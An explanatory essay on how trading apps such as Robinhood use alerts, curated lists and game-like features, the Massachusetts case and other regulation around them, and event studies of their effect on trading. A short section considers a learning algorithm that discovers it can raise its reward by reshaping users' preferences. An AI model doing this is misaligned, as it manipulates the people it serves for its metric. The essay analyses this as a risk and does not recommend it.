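# How Optimizing Systems Reshape Their Users' Preferences: Evidence from Trading Apps and AI

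## Choices, preferences and systems built to change behavior

Many digital products run on systems built to increase a metric, such as trades, viewing hours or approving ratings. They can do so by giving people more of what they already want or by changing what they want. Researchers in finance, psychology and artificial intelligence have studied when such changes happen, how to detect them, and whether a system could start to cause them without anyone planning it. Trading apps are a good starting point because their features are simple, regulators have catalogued them, and listed brokers must publish how they earn money.

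Suppose a woman owns a few shares of one company through Robinhood, an American commission-free broker. When the share price is down 5% on the day, her phone buzzes. She opens the app, checks her holding, scrolls to a list of the day's biggest movers and buys a stock she had never considered. Robinhood automatically sends an alert when a stock in a customer's portfolio has risen or fallen 5% within the day, according to Moss (2022) in *How Do Brokerages’ Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*. Customers who want fewer alerts can switch to a 10% threshold, according to Robinhood's help page *Price alerts*. When Robinhood announced the feature in *Smart Notifications* (2016), it told customers that if they were not always monitoring the market they “might miss out on an opportunity”.

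The woman's purchase is a choice, something a person does on one occasion. A preference is a lasting disposition to want some things over others, and it shows across many occasions and settings. The alert may well have caused her choice, and trading records can help test whether it did. We would need separate evidence to tell whether months of alerts would change her preferences.

### How a commission-free broker earns money

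Brokers used to charge customers a commission on each trade, but competition drove commissions to zero at many American firms. Tierney (2023), in *Prepared remarks of James Fallows Tierney*, told advisers to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that this removed a deterrent to excessive trading and led brokers to seek other revenue. Much of that revenue comes from market makers, trading firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. A market maker buys at one price (the bid), sells at a slightly higher one (the ask), and earns the difference (the spread). Its main risk is trading with someone who has better information. Ordinary investors rarely do, which makes their orders safer to fill, so market makers pay brokers to send them those orders, a practice called payment for order flow.

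Robinhood's fee is calculated differently for each product. On stocks, Robinhood receives a fixed percentage of the spread, the gap between the bid and ask prices, according to its *Form 10-K/A*, the company's annual report for 2025. If a share has a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.04, the fee is a percentage of four cents for each share. On options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price, the fee is charged per contract. On cryptocurrencies, it is a percentage of the order's value. Event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens, carry an ordinary commission.

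Together these payments make up most of Robinhood's revenue. Transactions brought in 59% of its $4.47 billion in 2025, including $1.12 billion from options and $302 million from ordinary stocks. Another 34% was net interest, including $573 million on margin loans (money that customers borrow from the broker to buy securities), and the remaining 7% came mainly from subscriptions and fees. In the third quarter of 2026, transactions brought in $867 million of $1.424 billion, a slightly higher share, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026).

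More trading usually means more revenue for a broker. Robinhood tells its shareholders that its transaction revenue depends on trading volume, and that it considers keeping its most active customers particularly important because they account for an outsized share of that volume. But a broker also earns interest on idle cash whether or not the customer trades, and it earns nothing further from a customer who loses money and leaves. In 2025, 1.7 million Robinhood customers emptied their accounts and stopped trading, whatever their reasons, while 2.5 million new ones joined. A broker that counts revenue over ten years has more reason to keep its customers solvent than one that counts this week's trades. Robinhood's financial disclosures show a motive to encourage trading, but they cannot show that anyone built a given feature for that purpose or that the feature works.

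### The features on the screen

The SEC defines digital engagement practices broadly as the design features, marketing methods and analytical tools that engage retail investors (ordinary people trading their own money) on a digital platform, whether or not the firm intended that effect. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) adopts this definition and treats gamification, the use of game elements outside games, as one type of digital engagement practice.

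Push notifications are messages that appear on the phone even when the app is closed. The 5% alert is one, though the threshold varies slightly between brokers. Public, a competing firm, uses 4.5% for stocks, according to its page *What are price alerts*. Curated lists show stocks picked by the app, such as the most popular or the biggest movers of the past 24 hours. Confetti is an animation that falls down the screen after a trade. *Gaming trading* (Hayes, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022), a review of trading apps for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found confetti alongside celebratory messages.

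A leaderboard ranks people, such as the traders with the highest returns in a later FCA experiment. Some writers also use the word for rankings of stocks, which are curated lists. Points and badges reward an activity with something worth little or no money. Prize draws can pay out, but users cannot predict whether, when or how much. The Ontario Securities Commission classifies such unpredictable rewards as "gamblification", along with scratch cards and talk of jackpots. Copy trading lets a user choose another trader whose trades the app then repeats automatically, so one choice can lead to many trades.

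Under the Ontario classification, alerts and lists of top-traded stocks are not gamification, because they work by drawing attention and showing what other people do. This explains a dispute about Robinhood that is mostly over what "gamification" means. MarketWatch quoted one commentator who thought it was a stretch to accuse Robinhood of gamification, since its app had no badges, leaderboards or points. Vicki Bogan, an economist at Cornell University, told the same outlet that the term covers interfaces meant to exploit people's natural biases to maximize trades. The woman in the example traded without encountering any game element, so it seems better to ask about specific features than about gamification.

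The same technique can encourage different behaviors. A progress bar can fill up as a user places trades or as she pays into a pension. The Ontario regulator lists better diversification and retirement saving among the techniques' possible benefits.

### From an alert to a trade

Why did she buy? There are at least six possible answers, and from outside they look much the same.

Perhaps the alert and the list only changed what she noticed. A shift in attention can change what people choose without changing what they want or believe. Nobody compares thousands of stocks with each other, so people are more likely to buy the ones that appear on the screen. Glaze, in *Fast-Thinking Attention and the Disposition Effect*, argues that push notifications trigger the fast, automatic kind of attention that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

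Or she got information. If she had long planned to buy whenever prices fell far enough, she learned from the alert that they had, and it served a preference she already had. Beliefs are closely related to information, but people can form beliefs that the facts on the screen do not support. For example, they may think that a stock must be good because many others hold it, or that they have a gift for trading because the app congratulates them after each order. The Ontario Securities Commission lists overconfidence among the possible harms.

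Mood may also explain her behavior. The Commission describes "hot" psychological states that spill over into later decisions, as when an unexpected bonus makes a person readier to gamble. These states soon pass. Another possible explanation is habit, which lasts longer. After enough notifications, a person reaches for the phone without deciding to. Finally, months of use may have given her a taste for risk, or for trading itself, that she did not have before, and only a new taste of this kind is a change of preference.

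Tierney distinguishes between two kinds of trades. Some people trade for excitement, much as others speed or gamble, and a lively app gives them what they want. Other trades happen only because something prominent on the screen induced a person to place an order. Neither kind of trading, even when heavy, is a sign that preferences have shifted. But the distinction doesn't explain how the thrill-seekers acquired their taste for trading. Some surely had it before they opened an account, while others may have picked it up from the app, and one day's trading records are not enough to distinguish the two groups.

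### Three tests for a change in preference

A preference shift is a change in preferences that a system causes, measured against how they would have developed without it. The comparison is necessary because people's preferences change anyway. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, economic security, hunger and arousal, and even through choosing, since people often value an option more once they have picked it. Given a suitable comparison group, three tests help distinguish a preference shift from changes that only resemble one.

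If an app has changed a user's preferences, the change should persist after the feature that caused it is gone. If she moves to a broker with no alerts or lists and within a week trades as she did before, the app was probably steering her attention or mood. The change should also carry over to settings where the app has no presence. A taste for risk should show in her pension fund or in a choice between two lotteries, while a reflex of tapping the phone when it buzzes will not. Finally, new information should not explain the change. Someone who learns from an app that options exist may trade them for life, at any broker, with the same appetite for risk as before. To check for this, a researcher can give everyone the same facts, correct mistaken beliefs, and see whether the difference remains.

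| What the feature changed | Lasts once the feature is gone? | Carries over to other settings? | Remains when everyone has the same facts and beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | No | No | Yes |
| Information or belief | Often | Often | No |
| Mood | No | Briefly | Yes, while the mood lasts |
| Habit | For a time | Rarely | Yes |
| Preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are expectations rather than laws. Some habits travel, and people drop real preferences for all sorts of reasons.

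Kanwal and Tran's view of preferences complicates the tests somewhat. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary urges through practical goals and personal identity to broad values, and as partly constructed in the act of choosing. In a classic experiment, people favored a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its death rate, though the odds were identical. Even if people form some preferences on the spot like this, there are probably still lasting ones for an app to shift, because the same review also covers commitments and values that hold steady for years, which the tests are meant to detect. Kanwal and Tran's definition of a preference includes an urge that vanishes with the alert, while the stricter definition treats that urge as a passing state.

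Their review also suggests that choosing reshapes preferences most when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. That would make new investors the people to watch, and Robinhood reports that often more than half of its new customers say this is their first brokerage account.

### Approval and manipulation

If the tests show that the woman's tastes have changed, a separate question is whether she endorses the change. That depends on her meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, or about how others may change them. They can conflict with what a person does every day. One app user told Hayes and colleagues of an “addiction habit” that would mean being on the app all the time, and judged it better to turn the notifications off. Another person might be glad that an app had taught her to save. Societies shape preferences on purpose, as Kanwal and Tran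 point out, through moral education and campaigns against smoking, so a shift is not bad in itself. Asking people whether they endorse a change is an imperfect test, because whatever changed their wants may also have changed their standards of approval.

Manipulation is influence, often hidden, that works around a person's own reasoning. It doesn't have to change her preferences. Hayes and colleagues found apps that sometimes set the default investment to a high amount, which could lead a customer to make one oversized trade without changing what she prefers. A friend can also change her preferences without manipulating her, by persuading her in open argument. The 5% alert is hard to classify. It reports a true fact, and the customer can switch it off. But if its effect comes from the buzz and the sight of a falling price, and hardly at all from what the fact implies about the stock's value,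 it works at least partly around her reasoning.

### What “optimizing” can mean

Calling an app "optimized for trading" can refer to any of three processes. In the simplest, people do the optimizing. Managers watch a metric, designers think up features that might raise it, and the company keeps the features that seem to help. Robinhood says it bases strategic decisions on funded customers, platform assets, net deposits, revenue per user and subscribers. The number of trades is not on that list, but revenue per user, which was $171 in 2025, generally rises when users trade more.

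Companies use A/B tests to base design decisions partly on data. The company shows one version of a screen to a random group of users and another version to the rest, compares the metric, and keeps the version that does better. After a few hundred tests, the app may contain a combination of design choices that no designer foresaw and nobody can fully explain.

A learning algorithm selects which message each user gets and when, records the response, and adjusts its next selection. Tierney worries much more about an app that learns which prompts get him to trade and then sends him more of them than about flashy design such as confetti.

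The three can look the same on the screen, so evidence about them has to come from inside the company or from patterns in which users receive what. The alert Moss describes follows a fixed rule that is the same for everyone who holds the stock. That means people designed it, perhaps using A/B tests, so it is a poor example of a machine that has learned something about its users.

How much a feature's origin matters depends on the claim. To show that a feature changed a choice, a researcher needs to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. To show that it changed a preference, the researcher also needs the three tests. Neither claim depends on where the feature came from. The origin is decisive for the claim that a system learned to change people's preferences because doing so raised its reward, the number it is built to increase. That claim requires a process, such as repeated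 A/B tests or an algorithm, that tries variants and keeps whatever raises the reward. The change in preferences must also raise the reward soon enough for the process to detect it. A one-week test cannot select a feature because of a taste that takes a year to form. It may still keep the feature because trades rose immediately, in which case the new taste is a by-product.

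## What complaints, company statements and rules reveal about trading-app design

Companies seldom publish why they built a feature or what their tests of it showed, so outsiders rely on regulators' complaints, the companies' replies, and rules proposed or adopted by governments. These documents are good evidence of which features the apps had, and fairly good evidence of what designers hoped users would do. They are much weaker evidence that the design caused users to do it.

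### What Massachusetts alleged

On December 16, 2020, the Massachusetts Securities Division accused Robinhood of luring inexperienced people into constant use of its app. The Division's *Administrative Complaint* describes in detail the app's features at the time. The home screen showed new customers a "first list" of stocks that Robinhood had chosen because they were popular among its own users. Another section had thirty lists, including "100 Most Popular," "Top Movers," and lists for cannabis and agriculture.

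Two push notifications linked to those lists. One, sent to customers who had not yet traded, began "Choosing stocks is hard", added a flexed-biceps emoji, and suggested starting with the stocks whose prices were changing the most. The other asked customers whether they couldn't decide what to buy, and linked to the 100 most popular stocks. The messages were presumably meant to make it easy to start trading, since a customer who never trades brings in no transaction revenue. But the size of a day's price move was an odd basis for choosing a first stock, since it has almost no bearing on whether the stock suits a beginner.

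In October 2019 Robinhood announced a cash management service and gave everyone who signed up early a numbered place in a queue. Customers could move up by tapping a picture of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day, and they moved down if they skipped a day. Those who used up their taps saw a message inviting them to come back tomorrow if they were "feeling tappy". The queue had nothing to do with securities and isn't evidence that Robinhood wanted more trades, but the penalty for missing a day was probably meant to get people to open the app daily.

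The Division also listed confetti, free stock for new customers and up to $500 a year in free stock for recommending Robinhood to others. Advertising for the new-customer offer mentioned Apple and Microsoft, though few people would receive those shares. According to Banking Dive, William Galvin, the state official in charge of the Division, objected that Robinhood presented investing as “some sort of game that you might be able to win”.

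According to the Massachusetts Securities Division, Robinhood used these techniques to get people to open the app and trade more often, which raised its revenue. The state's lawyers quoted no internal memo, test result or target to support this. They inferred the purpose from the features and from how Robinhood earns money. The inference seems sound for the two notifications, but it doesn't establish whether a manager simply thought of them or Robinhood selected them through a long series of A/B tests.

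### The customers who traded all day

According to the complaint, Customer One, who had no investment experience, made 12,748 trades in just over six months of 2020. That is about 92 a day, or roughly one every four minutes of the American stock market's six-and-a-half-hour day. Customer Two averaged 75 a day. At least 241 customers with no experience averaged five or more trades a day. Including customers with limited experience, the number was at least 670.

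Those numbers are small compared with the 486,598 accounts Robinhood had in Massachusetts. Even if all 670 lived in the state, they would make up about 0.14% of those accounts. Nearly everyone else with the same lists and notifications traded far less.

The Division also offered no comparison group, so a selection effect could explain much of the pattern. Someone who wants to place ninety trades a day has good reason to choose a broker that charges no commission. At $5 a trade, Customer One would have paid about $64,000 in commissions. The lack of commissions alone might account for much of this trading, even without features like confetti. To learn what the features did, we would have to compare these customers with similar people at an equally cheap broker without those features.

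These customers reported "no experience" on a form. The complaint may understate the number of beginners, because customers who wanted to trade options had a motive to claim more experience than they had. The Division later reported that Robinhood approved people under 21 who claimed more than three years of options trading, and approved others only minutes after rejecting them.

Options approvals are also the part of the complaint that depends least on psychology. Robinhood's policy required a medium or high tolerance for risk, plus either some investment experience or at least four completed orders. The Division counted at least 680 Massachusetts customers whom Robinhood approved but who did not qualify. Half of them, 340 people, had no experience and had never placed a trade on the app. Approval gave these customers access to a riskier product, and any who went on to trade options may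 have done so simply because they now could.

### When is a list a recommendation?

In April 2021, the Division said it would seek to revoke Robinhood's license in the state, and Robinhood publicly defended itself. Its *Statement on Massachusetts Securities Division Complaint* (2021) called the attempt elitist and rejected the picture of its customers as naive. It also argued that showing people a list of companies in a sector, or telling them how the stocks they own have moved, is not a recommendation. Many of the thirty lists covered sectors, but the two that Robinhood promoted in its notifications ranked stocks by popularity and by price movement, and the statement did not mention those two. The Division had compared offering such lists to a broker handing a customer a list of stocks, acting surprised when she buys from it, and then insisting that he recommended nothing.

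Many of a broker's duties under American law begin when the broker makes a recommendation. Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule adopted in 2019, requires brokers who recommend a trade to act in the customer's best interest. In March 2020 Massachusetts went further and adopted a fiduciary rule, which requires brokers who give advice to do so without regard to their own financial interest. Robinhood responded that it was a "self-directed" broker that gave no advice.

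A ranked list can lead thousands of people to a stock without being a recommendation. Tierney argues that the established legal definition of "recommendation" is broad enough to cover some digital engagement practices. He would build on the old law against churning, in which a broker trades a client's account excessively to collect commissions. An app that keeps prompting its customers to trade gets them to churn their own accounts. He concedes that a practice outside the definition may not be subject to the duties attached to recommendations, however much it influences customers.

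The courts never ruled on the state's factual allegations. Robinhood sued in April 2021 to block the case, arguing that the state had no authority to adopt the fiduciary rule. A judge refused to halt enforcement during the suit, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood loses bid to halt enforcement of Massachusetts fiduciary rule* (2021). In March 2022 another judge of the same court struck the rule down, as NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers, reported. The state's highest court reversed that decision on August 25, 2023. In *Robinhood Financial LLC vs. Secretary of the Commonwealth*, Wendlandt (2023) held for the court that the state had the authority to adopt the rule and that federal law did not displace it. The opinion expressly set aside the dispute over whether Robinhood makes recommendations. The ruling let the state's case go forward, but it is not evidence of how the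 app affected users.

### The end of confetti

Robinhood had dropped the confetti long before then. It had used confetti since 2016 and announced the replacement on March 31, 2021, fifteen weeks after the complaint. According to Robinhood (2021), the same confetti design had marked several "firsts", including a customer's first trade, first steps with cash management and successful referrals. New animations would mark a first investment, a deposit or a subscription to Robinhood Gold, the paid tier. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood drops the confetti, but advisers aren't convinced* (2021) described them as floating geometric shapes.

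Explaining why Robinhood dropped the confetti, Madhu Muthukumar, a senior product director, said that criticism of it had become a distraction from the company's efforts to encourage first-time investors, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Robinhood cans the confetti, unveils new celebratory designs*. Rich Bessel, the head of design, called the new animations "moments of pause". Robinhood was preparing to go public at the time. In its legal reply to Massachusetts, the company had argued that the confetti was lawful and that a first trade was a milestone worth celebrating, especially for people long excluded from the markets. Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave that argument some support in the same article. He thought active trading might do worse over the long run than holding a low-cost index fund, but he saw some good in anything that brings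 people into the markets.

Neither executive said whether confetti had increased trading, and we can't tell from its removal. A firm facing criticism might drop a feature because it was useless, or drop a useful one because keeping it would hurt the business more than losing it.

The Division and Robinhood also disagreed about how often the app showed confetti. In 2020 the Division alleged that it followed every trade, while Robinhood described it as a celebration of firsts. When the Division settled the case, it mentioned confetti only after a customer's first trade. That is much closer to Robinhood's description, so the narrower version is probably right. The frequency matters because confetti after every trade could act as a small repeated reward and help form a habit, which a single burst could hardly do.

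### What the settlement settled

Robinhood and Massachusetts settled on January 18, 2024, according to GRIP's *Robinhood settles with Mass. regulator over its ‘gamification’ features*. Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million. The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024) also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to check the changes and review how the firm used lists, interfaces and digital engagement practices with inexperienced customers. The restrictions on app features apply only to Massachusetts customers.

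| Feature | The Division's description in 2020 | Its description in 2024 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confetti | After each trade | After a customer's first trade | Ended March 31, 2021; permanent ban, which extends to celebratory images tied to how often people trade |
| Notifications linking to lists | Sent to customers, including some who had not yet traded | Each sent once, to some customers who had just funded an account | Ended by January 2022; permanent ban |
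| Free stock | Promoted with famous names despite low odds | The same, with a "scratch-off" motion to reveal the prize | Scratch-off ended April 5, 2021; permanent ban on features that mimic games of chance |
| Tapping to move up a waitlist | Up to 1,000 taps a day | The same | Ended; permanent ban |
| Lists drawn from customers' trading | On display to all customers | On display to all customers | Kept, with a label explaining that the data are Robinhood's own |

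Robinhood also had to remove emojis from messages about a transaction. The settlement still allows the lists and alerts about price changes, so the woman whose phone buzzed when her stock fell 5% could get the same alert in Boston today. If lists and alerts lead to trades mainly by directing attention, as Tierney suspects, they may matter more than the features the state banned, which were the ones that looked most like a game.

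The $7.5 million fine settled more than the gamification claims. The complaint also covered trading outages, including one that shut customers out for all of March 2, 2020, when the Dow Jones index made what was then its largest one-day gain in points. And the settlement closed a separate investigation of a 2021 data breach that exposed names, email addresses or phone numbers of about 117,000 Massachusetts consumers. The Massachusetts Securities Division did not divide the fine among these matters.

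The settlement also does not establish that the features worked as alleged. Robinhood admitted the facts about the data breach but neither admitted nor denied those about its app. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges* called this combination unusual. The order bars people from using it elsewhere as evidence of wrongdoing. Even a full admission would have left open whether the app changed users' preferences. The state accused Robinhood of encouraging frequent and unsuitable trading, and it neither needed nor tried to show that anyone's preferences had changed.

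### The American attempt to regulate optimization

Federal regulators came closer to asking what the apps were designed to do. On August 27, 2021, the SEC (2021) asked the public for information about digital engagement practices, including the tools and methods firms use to develop them. Gary Gensler, then its chair, said that firms often design such practices to increase revenue, data collection or time spent on the platform, and that this could put a platform's interests in conflict with investors' interests. The request contained 91 sets of questions, according to Potomac Law's *SEC Seeks Comment on Digital Customer Engagement Practices Including Gamification*, and the examples in the request included streaks, badges, notifications, celebrations for trading, curated lists and chatbots. Gensler was well placed to know what firms were doing, but he made his statement at the start of an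 inquiry and included no data.

On July 26, 2023, the SEC (2023) voted 3–2 to propose rules on predictive data analytics, its term for software that predicts what investors will do, and on similar technologies (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*). The rules would have required a firm that used a "covered technology" in dealing with investors to eliminate or neutralize the effect of related conflicts of interest (Tang and Schmieder, 2023, *SEC Proposes Rules to Address Conflicts of Interests*). The firm would also have needed written policies for doing so.

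A broker's software might learn that some customers place an order whenever they get a message about the day's biggest movers. If it sends them more of these messages, the broker earns more. Under the traditional American approach, the broker would mainly have to disclose that it profits when customers trade. The SEC's proposal would have required it to change the software or otherwise remove the effect of the conflict of interest, and Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* pointed out this shift. There is a good argument for the stricter approach here, because a message that works by catching someone's attention at the right moment may work just as well on a customer who has read the disclosure.

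Most of the criticism concerned the proposal's breadth. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Sweeping New Rules on Use of Data Analytics* warned that "covered technology" went far beyond what most people would call predictive analytics. A definition that wide might have covered a fixed 5% price alert as well as software that learns whom to prompt. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reported that the Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to broad and prescriptive burdens on firms' use of technology.

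On June 12, 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with thirteen others. In its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC said it did not intend to issue final rules and that any later attempt would need a new proposal. It did not say whether the technology harms investors, so the withdrawal, like the proposal, is not a verdict on the evidence. The withdrawal also removed a possible source of information about how these systems work. Dechert's lawyers had expected the rules to force firms to do extensive testing and write detailed policies. Those records might have shown what each feature was meant to increase, which the Massachusetts complaint did not show.

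### Britain, the European Union and IOSCO

The UK's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. Regulators can therefore consider how a notification is likely to affect customers without first deciding whether it counts as advice or a recommendation.

In 2025 the FCA published a review of 12 trading-app firms. All of them showed awareness that they should use features such as notifications responsibly, though this does not establish that they did. The FCA found that some firms did not adequately check whether customers understood high-risk investments, and that some needed to reconsider whether their prices gave good value. It urged firms to take account of these findings and of a companion study of account data, which did not directly link the features to losses.

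The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators, published its final report on digital engagement practices in May 2025. IOSCO can recommend good practice to its members but cannot impose rules on brokers.

A 2024 European Union law bans brokers from accepting payment for order flow, which gives them a reason to encourage trading. Member states that already allowed the practice could delay the ban only until June 30, 2026. A regulator can enforce the ban without proving that any alert or list changed anyone's behavior. But brokers still have other reasons to encourage trading, since they can earn commissions or a markup on each order. Another EU law, which applies from June 2026, forbids firms to use deceptive or manipulative interfaces when consumers enter into financial contracts online, regardless of how the firms earn their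 revenue.

### Event contracts and AI agents

The newer disputes are about products that hardly existed when Massachusetts filed its complaint. In a lawsuit in a federal court in California, the plaintiffs allege that Robinhood tricks consumers into illegal gambling by presenting event contracts, which they say are really sports bets, as a “modern, sophisticated form of investing”, according to Law360's *Robinhood Accused Of Tricking Users Into Illegal Betting*. This too is only an allegation. If it is true, Robinhood mainly changed what its customers believed they were buying. Someone who would never walk into a betting shop might buy an event contract because she thinks it is an investment, and stop once someone explains what it is. Her taste for gambling would be the same as before. It would have changed if she had learned to enjoy betting this way and kept at it after the explanation.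 The product's label is not enough to tell which of these happened.

AI trading agents raise a harder problem because the customer no longer places each order. On May 27, 2026, Robinhood began letting customers hand stock trading to an AI agent, and it added options soon afterwards, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Public had started to introduce its own version in March, and SoFi and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June. A customer who connects an agent makes one large choice, much as she does in copy trading, and the agent then places the orders. Ninety trades a day in her account may reflect her instructions, the agent's design or the broker's defaults, so they are weak evidence of how much she likes to trade.

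On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about such products to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, and asked for answers by July 31. Finder describes the letter as a request for information, not an accusation of wrongdoing. Robinhood classifies the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and the lawmakers fear that this could let brokers avoid the usual investor protections. Robinhood made a similar argument in its Massachusetts defense, saying that customers directed their own trading. The lawmakers also asked about herding, since many agents with similar training might place the same trades at once and make prices swing more. They urged the SEC to go back to its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics.

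## What real trading records show

To find out whether alerts and lists made people trade, researchers look for moments in trading records when something changed abruptly. If an alert goes out at 11:03 and people trade far more at 11:05 than at 11:00, the alert is a likely cause, because the customers can't have changed much in five minutes. Comparing the customers of two apps is much less informative, because different kinds of traders may choose different apps.

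### The fifteen minutes after an alert

Robinhood alerts customers when a stock has moved 5% since the previous day's close, so anyone with price records can work out when the alerts were sent. Moss did this for U.S. stocks from 2017 through 2020 and identified about 137,000 alerts for rises and 142,000 for falls. He then counted how often ordinary investors traded each stock in 15-minute windows before and after the alert.

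Public records of stock trades don't name the customer or the broker, so Moss had to infer which trades came from ordinary investors. Exchanges quote most stocks in whole cents, but market makers often fill an ordinary investor's order at a price a fraction of a cent better. A trade at $20.0399 therefore probably came from an ordinary investor, though not necessarily from a Robinhood customer.

In this event study, Moss compared trading in each window with trading just before the alert, for the same stock on the same day. That comparison alone would exaggerate the alert's effect, because a stock nearing a 5% move is already attracting interest, and retail trading began to climb about an hour before the alert. Moss corrected for this using the trades of professional investors, who react to price moves but are unlikely to react to Robinhood's alerts. He scaled their trading to match the retail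 climb before the alert, used the scaled trading after the alert to estimate what retail trading would have been without it, and subtracted that estimate from actual retail trading.

After this correction, retail trading still jumped by about 25%. Retail trades averaged 29 in the 15 minutes before an alert about a rise, and about eight more in the 15 minutes after it. The jump faded within about an hour. Moss estimates that only 1% of the Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded during that hour.

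The 25% probably understates the effect on Robinhood's own customers, because the 29 trades include some by customers of other brokers, who got no such alert. If a third of the 29 came from Robinhood, roughly its share of trading among the large retail brokers in June 2020, eight extra trades would be an increase of about 80%.

To check whether people were simply reacting to round numbers, Moss ran a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where no effect should appear. The jump was about 85% smaller for stocks that moved 4% but never reached 5%. He also found no significant change for stocks that crossed 5% while Robinhood's systems were down.

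Neither test is conclusive alone. Customers may react more to a 5% move than to a 4% move because five is a rounder number, and an outage stops customers from trading whether an alert or a glance at the screen prompted them. But the sudden jump at the 5% alert threshold is hard to explain without the alerts, since it nearly vanishes at 4% and is absent when Robinhood is down. Moss's result is good evidence of a treatment effect on choices.

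Failed deliveries could provide an even cleaner comparison. In Chen's *Push to Read and Trade*, about 7% of push notifications never reach investors because of technical problems, so who receives one is close to random. In the preliminary results, investors whose notifications arrived spent more time reading news and clicked on more stocks.

### Selling after rises and buying after falls

The extra trades went in opposite directions depending on what the alert reported.

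| | Alert about a 5% rise | Alert about a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra retail trades in the next 15 minutes | About 8 | About 6 |
| Extra sales | About 6 | About 1 |
| Extra purchases | About 2 | About 5 |
| Balance of retail trades before the alert | 6% net buying | 2% net selling |
| Balance of retail trades after the alert | 10% net selling | 10% net buying |

The balance of buying and selling after an alert differed depending on whether the stock had risen or fallen, so customers must have used the news of the price move, whether they read it in the alert or saw it when they opened the app. If alerts had only reminded customers of a stock, the balance should have been about the same in both cases. Most people who get an alert already own the stock, so they can sell it as easily as buy more, and a reminder alone gives them no reason to prefer either.

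Attention could still matter a good deal. Many investors tend to sell stocks that have gone up and hold those that have gone down, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Glaze found that Robinhood's notifications strengthened this tendency. An alert could get more people to act on this existing habit when they would otherwise have been thinking about something else.

The January 2022 draft of Moss's paper describes the rule for telling buys from sells the wrong way round, which needs checking before anyone relies on the directions it reports. A buyer who gets a slightly better price pays just under a whole-cent price, while a seller receives just over one. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies the rule this way, but Moss's draft states the reverse. This is probably a slip in the text, and Glaze's finding fits the directions Moss reports.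 If his calculations contained the same slip, though, customers would have bought after rises and sold after falls. The argument against a pure attention effect would still hold, since it only requires that the direction of trading depended on the news.

Customers also responded to how information looked. Robinhood plots a company's actual and expected earnings for the past four quarters as dots on a chart and scales the vertical axis to fit them. The same gap between the two therefore looks large if profits have been steady and small if they have swung widely. Moss found that trading after alerts varied with how large the gap looked on the chart, but not with its size relative to the share price, the measure accounting researchers commonly use. The effect was modest, with an earnings surprise one standard deviation better offsetting about 6% of the net selling after a price rise. But the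 pattern appeared only after Robinhood began showing earnings in January 2017, which suggests that the display caused it.

Trades made after alerts were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than trades made before them. Moss tested whether the balance of retail buying and selling predicted a stock's return over the next week. It predicted returns slightly better after alerts about price rises, and no better or worse after alerts about price falls.

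None of this shows a change in preferences. The burst of trading fades within an hour, as we would expect if alerts work through attention and information. However, Moss's data can't rule out a slower change because they don't identify the traders, so we can't check whether someone who has received 500 alerts wants something different from what she wanted when she joined.

### Twenty stocks on a list

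The woman in the opening example bought a stock she didn't already own after seeing it on a list of the day's biggest movers. Barber and colleagues studied this kind of purchase using Robinhood's counts of how many customers held each stock, which the company published until August 2020. On a typical day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood customers, compared with 24% among retail investors in general.

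Barber and colleagues used the outage of March 2, 2020, one of those in the Massachusetts complaint, to study what Robinhood's customers traded. While Robinhood was down, the retail share of trading fell by 0.7 percentage points in the average stock. It fell by 4.9 points, more than a quarter of its usual level, in the 50 stocks most likely to draw attention because of things like extreme returns, news and Google searches. The customers didn't choose when the outage happened, so this is strong evidence that they traded attention-grabbing stocks especially heavily.

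The outages are much weaker evidence about the cause, because an outage removes Robinhood's customers and the app's design at the same moment. Many of those customers were new to investing, and earlier research has found that inexperienced investors are more easily swayed by attention at any broker. The outage results could therefore come entirely from a selection effect.

To isolate the effect of the app's design, Barber and colleagues studied Robinhood's "Top Movers" list. Most financial websites show the day's gainers and losers separately and tend to display the gainers more prominently. Robinhood ranked 20 stocks by the size of the move in either direction, so a stock that had fallen 30% appeared above one that had risen 25%. If the list guided purchases, Robinhood customers should have bought big losers about as eagerly as big gainers, while other investors should have favored the gainers.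 The trading records show both patterns. Retail investors in general made about 133 fewer net purchases of a losing stock than of a gaining stock of the same rank, roughly the effect of dropping ten places in the ranking.

The list included only companies worth more than $300 million. This cutoff lets us separate the list's effect from any tendency of Robinhood to attract more people who like to buy fallen stocks. A company worth $310 million is much like one worth $290 million, and the same customers could buy either, but only the larger one could appear on the list. Barber and colleagues compared stocks on either side of the cutoff that had made similarly large moves. The number of new Robinhood holders jumped at $300 million but not at $250 million, where the list's rules did not change.

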